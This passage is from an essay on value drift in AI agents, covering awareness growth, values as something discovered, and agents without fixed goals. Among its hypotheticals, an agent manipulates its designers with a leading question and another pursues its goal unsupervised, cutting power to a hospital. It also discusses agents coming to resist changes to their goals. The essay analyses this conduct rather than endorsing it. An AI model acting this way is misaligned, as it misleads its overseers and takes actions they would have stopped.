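Economists and philosophers study a broader version of the same problem under the name "awareness growth", the discovery of possibilities that an agent had not previously conceived. Most of this work is about beliefs. The best-known rule is called reverse Bayesianism, and it requires the relative probabilities of old possibilities to stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the formula,

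π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F),

where π₀ and π₁ are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery, and E and F are any events that it could already describe.

The rule would help the agent in the hangar if it learned that its manufacturer also starts up agents on a planet C, which it had never heard of. The agent could give C a probability of 0.1 and scale A and B down to 0.72 and 0.18, which keeps the odds between them at four to one.

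Halpern and Piermont (2020) argue instead, in *Dynamic Awareness*, that an agent's whole outlook may change when it becomes aware of something new. In their example, one agent believes that another isn't rational, and changes its mind merely by becoming aware of a fact it had not thought of. Someone who sees a farmer spraying water on fruit trees during a frost might conclude, at odds of three to one, that the farmer is a fool. Then she becomes aware that water gives off heat as it freezes, which protects the buds. She could describe both possibilities, "fool" and "sensible farmer", from the start, but their odds should now reverse.

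A more general rule in *Unforeseen Evidence* can allow for this. The agent first extends its beliefs to the new possibilities and then conditions on whatever the discovery has shown. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which there is nothing to condition on. London and Mohseni also depart from the strict rule by letting an act become more or less probable when the agent refines it, though the agent can't expect the probability to rise or fall on average.

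The models generally assume that values survive awareness growth, so none of this shows that they do. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) points out that a key axiom behind reverse Bayesianism is that risk preferences don't vary with awareness, and that research on games with unawareness makes the same assumption. For example, a diamond maximizer that preferred 90 diamonds for certain to an even chance of 150 must still prefer the 90 after it learns about neutrons. This is a reasonable way to isolate how awareness affects belief, but it makes every discovery in these models ordinary learning by assumption. The models therefore can't show whether a real agent's discoveries are ordinary learning too.

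The philosopher Laurie Paul has argued that the principles of rational choice give no guidance on many of life's most significant decisions, because one option would transform the person choosing. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, treat such choices as cases in which a person anticipates awareness growth. London and Mohseni report that the pair had earlier proposed the principle that rational agents in such cases should not expect their preference rankings to change.

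This looks too strict as a general requirement. A man who knows he will stop liking mutton at sixty isn't irrational, and he has no reason to stop eating it now. The requirement works better as a warning sign. If an agent can already predict which way its ranking of outcomes will change, the change is unlikely to be a discovery, because the agent could already have revised its ranking to reflect anything it knew. The agent with the undated goal shows this warning sign, because it knows on Monday that it will favour planet B on Tuesday.

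### Values as something people discover

Wentworth and Lorell note that people say things such as "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I was wrong", which sounds like a corrected belief rather than a new desire. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they propose that human brains treat reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust, as evidence about what the person values, and revise their beliefs about those values using roughly the same reasoning they use for everything else. Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt had already described an idealized agent that treats reward as evidence in this way, mainly to prevent AIXI-like agents from tampering with their own rewards.

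Wentworth and Lorell treat reward as evidence of a person's values, and compare those values to an object that exists only in a computer-generated video. A viewer can still notice a scratch on the object and predict that the scratch will be there when the object turns round again. The object is real in the sense that the images are much easier to summarize as many views of one thing. Similarly, a person's values are real to the extent that her reward signals can be summarized compactly as the output of one consistent valuation. They stress that whether the signals can be summarized this way is an empirical question, and that if they can't, there are no values for her to discover.

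This gives Wentworth and Lorell a test for telling a changed value from a changed belief about a value. If the video shows one object early on and a different one later, the object has changed. If a viewer notices a feathery patch, then replays the earlier footage and finds that the patch was always there, only her belief has changed. Likewise, someone may believe that he values power above almost everything else, then feel unexpectedly squeamish about trampling on a colleague. If he would always have felt that way, he was wrong about his values. Ageing and pregnancy can alter people's reward signals for years, and Wentworth and Lorell count the result as a real change in values. But they treat a drug rush as a fault in the screen, because drugs are known to cause misleading rewards.

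A commenter objected that this equates value with reward, citing rats deprived of salt. A rat finds very salty food unpleasant at first, but rewarding once it is short of salt. The commenter thought it more illuminating to say that the rat valued a stable internal balance all along. If the rat values balance, its utility function stays the same, and only the expected utility of eating salt has risen. If it values the taste of salt for its own sake, the utility it assigns to that taste has changed.

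The reply was that the test already gives the commenter's answer. If "the rat values balance" summarizes all the rewards better than "it disliked salt and then liked it", balance was the value throughout. This is correct, but the result can depend on how much evidence there is. After one reversal, the two summaries are about equally short, so someone who has had only one in her life may have no way to tell whether her values changed or she learned more about what they refer to. After twenty reversals, a summary that treats each one as a change of values has to list twenty dates, while a single rule about balance covers them all.

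The drug case also drew criticism. Some people say that a drug is interfering with their rewards, while others say that they like it and want more. One critic argued that the two groups differ in how they feel about the idea of taking the drug. If so, someone who calls the rush a faulty reward signal is expressing a preference rather than detecting an error. Another commenter asked about a child whose peers have a puritan work ethic, and who comes to find dutiful work rewarding. With different parents, she might have found solving puzzles just as rewarding. As an adult she can discover that she values hard work, and her reward signals will support this, but her upbringing produced those signals. The theory explains well how a person can be wrong about her values at a given time, but it is less helpful about whether she should accept the process that gave them to her.

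### Agents without fixed goals

All three answers assume that there is something for learning to preserve, complete or discover. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, a discussion on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned that assumption for artificial agents. People arguing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly anything a person can do with their mind, often picture a "wrapper", an outer layer that holds a fixed final goal and directs all the system's intelligence toward it. The usual argument that agents guard their goals applies to an agent with this structure, but it doesn't explain why the structure would emerge. An AGI might instead resemble a thoughtful person who is uncertain about morality and open to persuasion.

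One participant in the discussion suggested that real learning systems have something like a continuous distribution over possible goals, which depends strongly on the situation and changes as the system encounters new situations. The participant expected moral uncertainty to arise by default in systems trained on complex rewards, but doubted that people could persuade an AGI much smarter than themselves.

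If this picture is right, much of the argument about drift wrongly assumes that the system had a single ranking to drift away from. That assumption may be less wrong than it looks if descriptions of outcomes include the setting. A person who puts honesty before kindness in a courtroom and does the reverse at a deathbed can then have one consistent ranking, and her values drift only if she starts to rank things differently in the same setting. The assumption is harder to defend when the system meets a situation unlike any it has met before. It has no earlier ranking for that situation, so its response is again a choice that its old values did not settle.

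A good counterargument is that unstable goals may become stable. An agent that builds a wall on Mondays and knocks it down on Tuesdays achieves nothing, so on both days it has a reason to settle on a compromise. Even an agent without a fixed goal can therefore want one. Agents with steadier goals also tend to get more done, so processes that select for effectiveness will favour them. This makes some stability likely in very capable agents that can modify themselves. It doesn't show which goal they will settle on, and that may depend on what they happen to have learned by then. Developers can also keep changing a system's goals by retraining it, whatever the system would prefer.

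### Three questions about the same change

People who disagree about whether a change is value drift are often asking different questions. One is whether the agent's ranking of fully described outcomes has changed. Another is whether the earlier agent would endorse the change, meaning it would rather allow the change than prevent it, judging by the utilities it had at the time. A third is whether the designers would endorse the change, given what they were trying to achieve.

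| Value term and what happens | Has the ranking changed? | Would the earlier agent endorse the change? | Would the designers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The planet I am on at launch": a star reading points to B, and the agent shields B | No | Yes | Yes if they wanted the launch planet shielded, no if they wanted A |
| "The planet I am on": the agent travels from A to B, and then favours B | Not if a full description includes the marked time, but its ranking of complete histories has reversed | No | Yes if they wanted a guard for whichever planet it visits, otherwise no |
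| "John Smith's health": he turns out to be dead, and the agent turns to its other goal, saving electricity | No | Yes | Probably not |
| "John Smith's health": two men fit, and the designers say they meant the younger one | No, if the agent treated this as a question of fact | Yes | Yes |
| "Carbon": the agent learns about isotopes and stops counting carbon-14 | Unsettled, because its old values didn't cover isotopes | It had no view | It depends on what the diamonds are for |
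| "Chocolate bar": the agent asks a leading question and gets a loose definition | No | Yes | No |

The two John Smith cases differ only in the last column. When the agent asks which man its designers meant, they get what they wanted. When the man is dead, the agent follows its utility function just as faithfully and may start switching off the lights in his hospital, though its designers would probably have preferred it to stop and tell them.

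An agent whose goal is to satisfy whatever definition the designers adopt loses nothing by asking the leading question, though the designers do. A researcher who uses "drift" for any departure from what the designers wanted would call this a clear example, but a decision theorist would deny that it is drift.

A change in the ranking doesn't settle the other two questions either. The agent that gives itself a penalty for breaking promises to Alice changes its ranking, and its earlier self approves. The faulty update that switches an agent from the whereabouts rule to the designers' rule also changes the ranking, but the earlier agent would have resisted it. Yet if the designers had planet A in mind all along, that update produces the agent they meant to build.

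The carbon case is the one on which the four answers differ. A Bayesian can say that the agent's values haven't drifted if there is a fact about what the designers would have said about isotopes and the agent has correctly worked it out. Someone who believes in unsettled choices will say that the agent has acquired a small new value. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, a person in the agent's position would have to ask whether her earlier reactions already fitted a valuation that left carbon-14 out. Those who doubt that agents have fixed goals will consider it normal that the agent's ranking was incomplete until the agent needed it.

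If "drift" means only a change in the ranking, researchers can test for it, as in the experiment with the two funds. But that test alone would miss the leading question, and it would flag a faulty update that happened to give the agent the goal its designers had wanted from the start.
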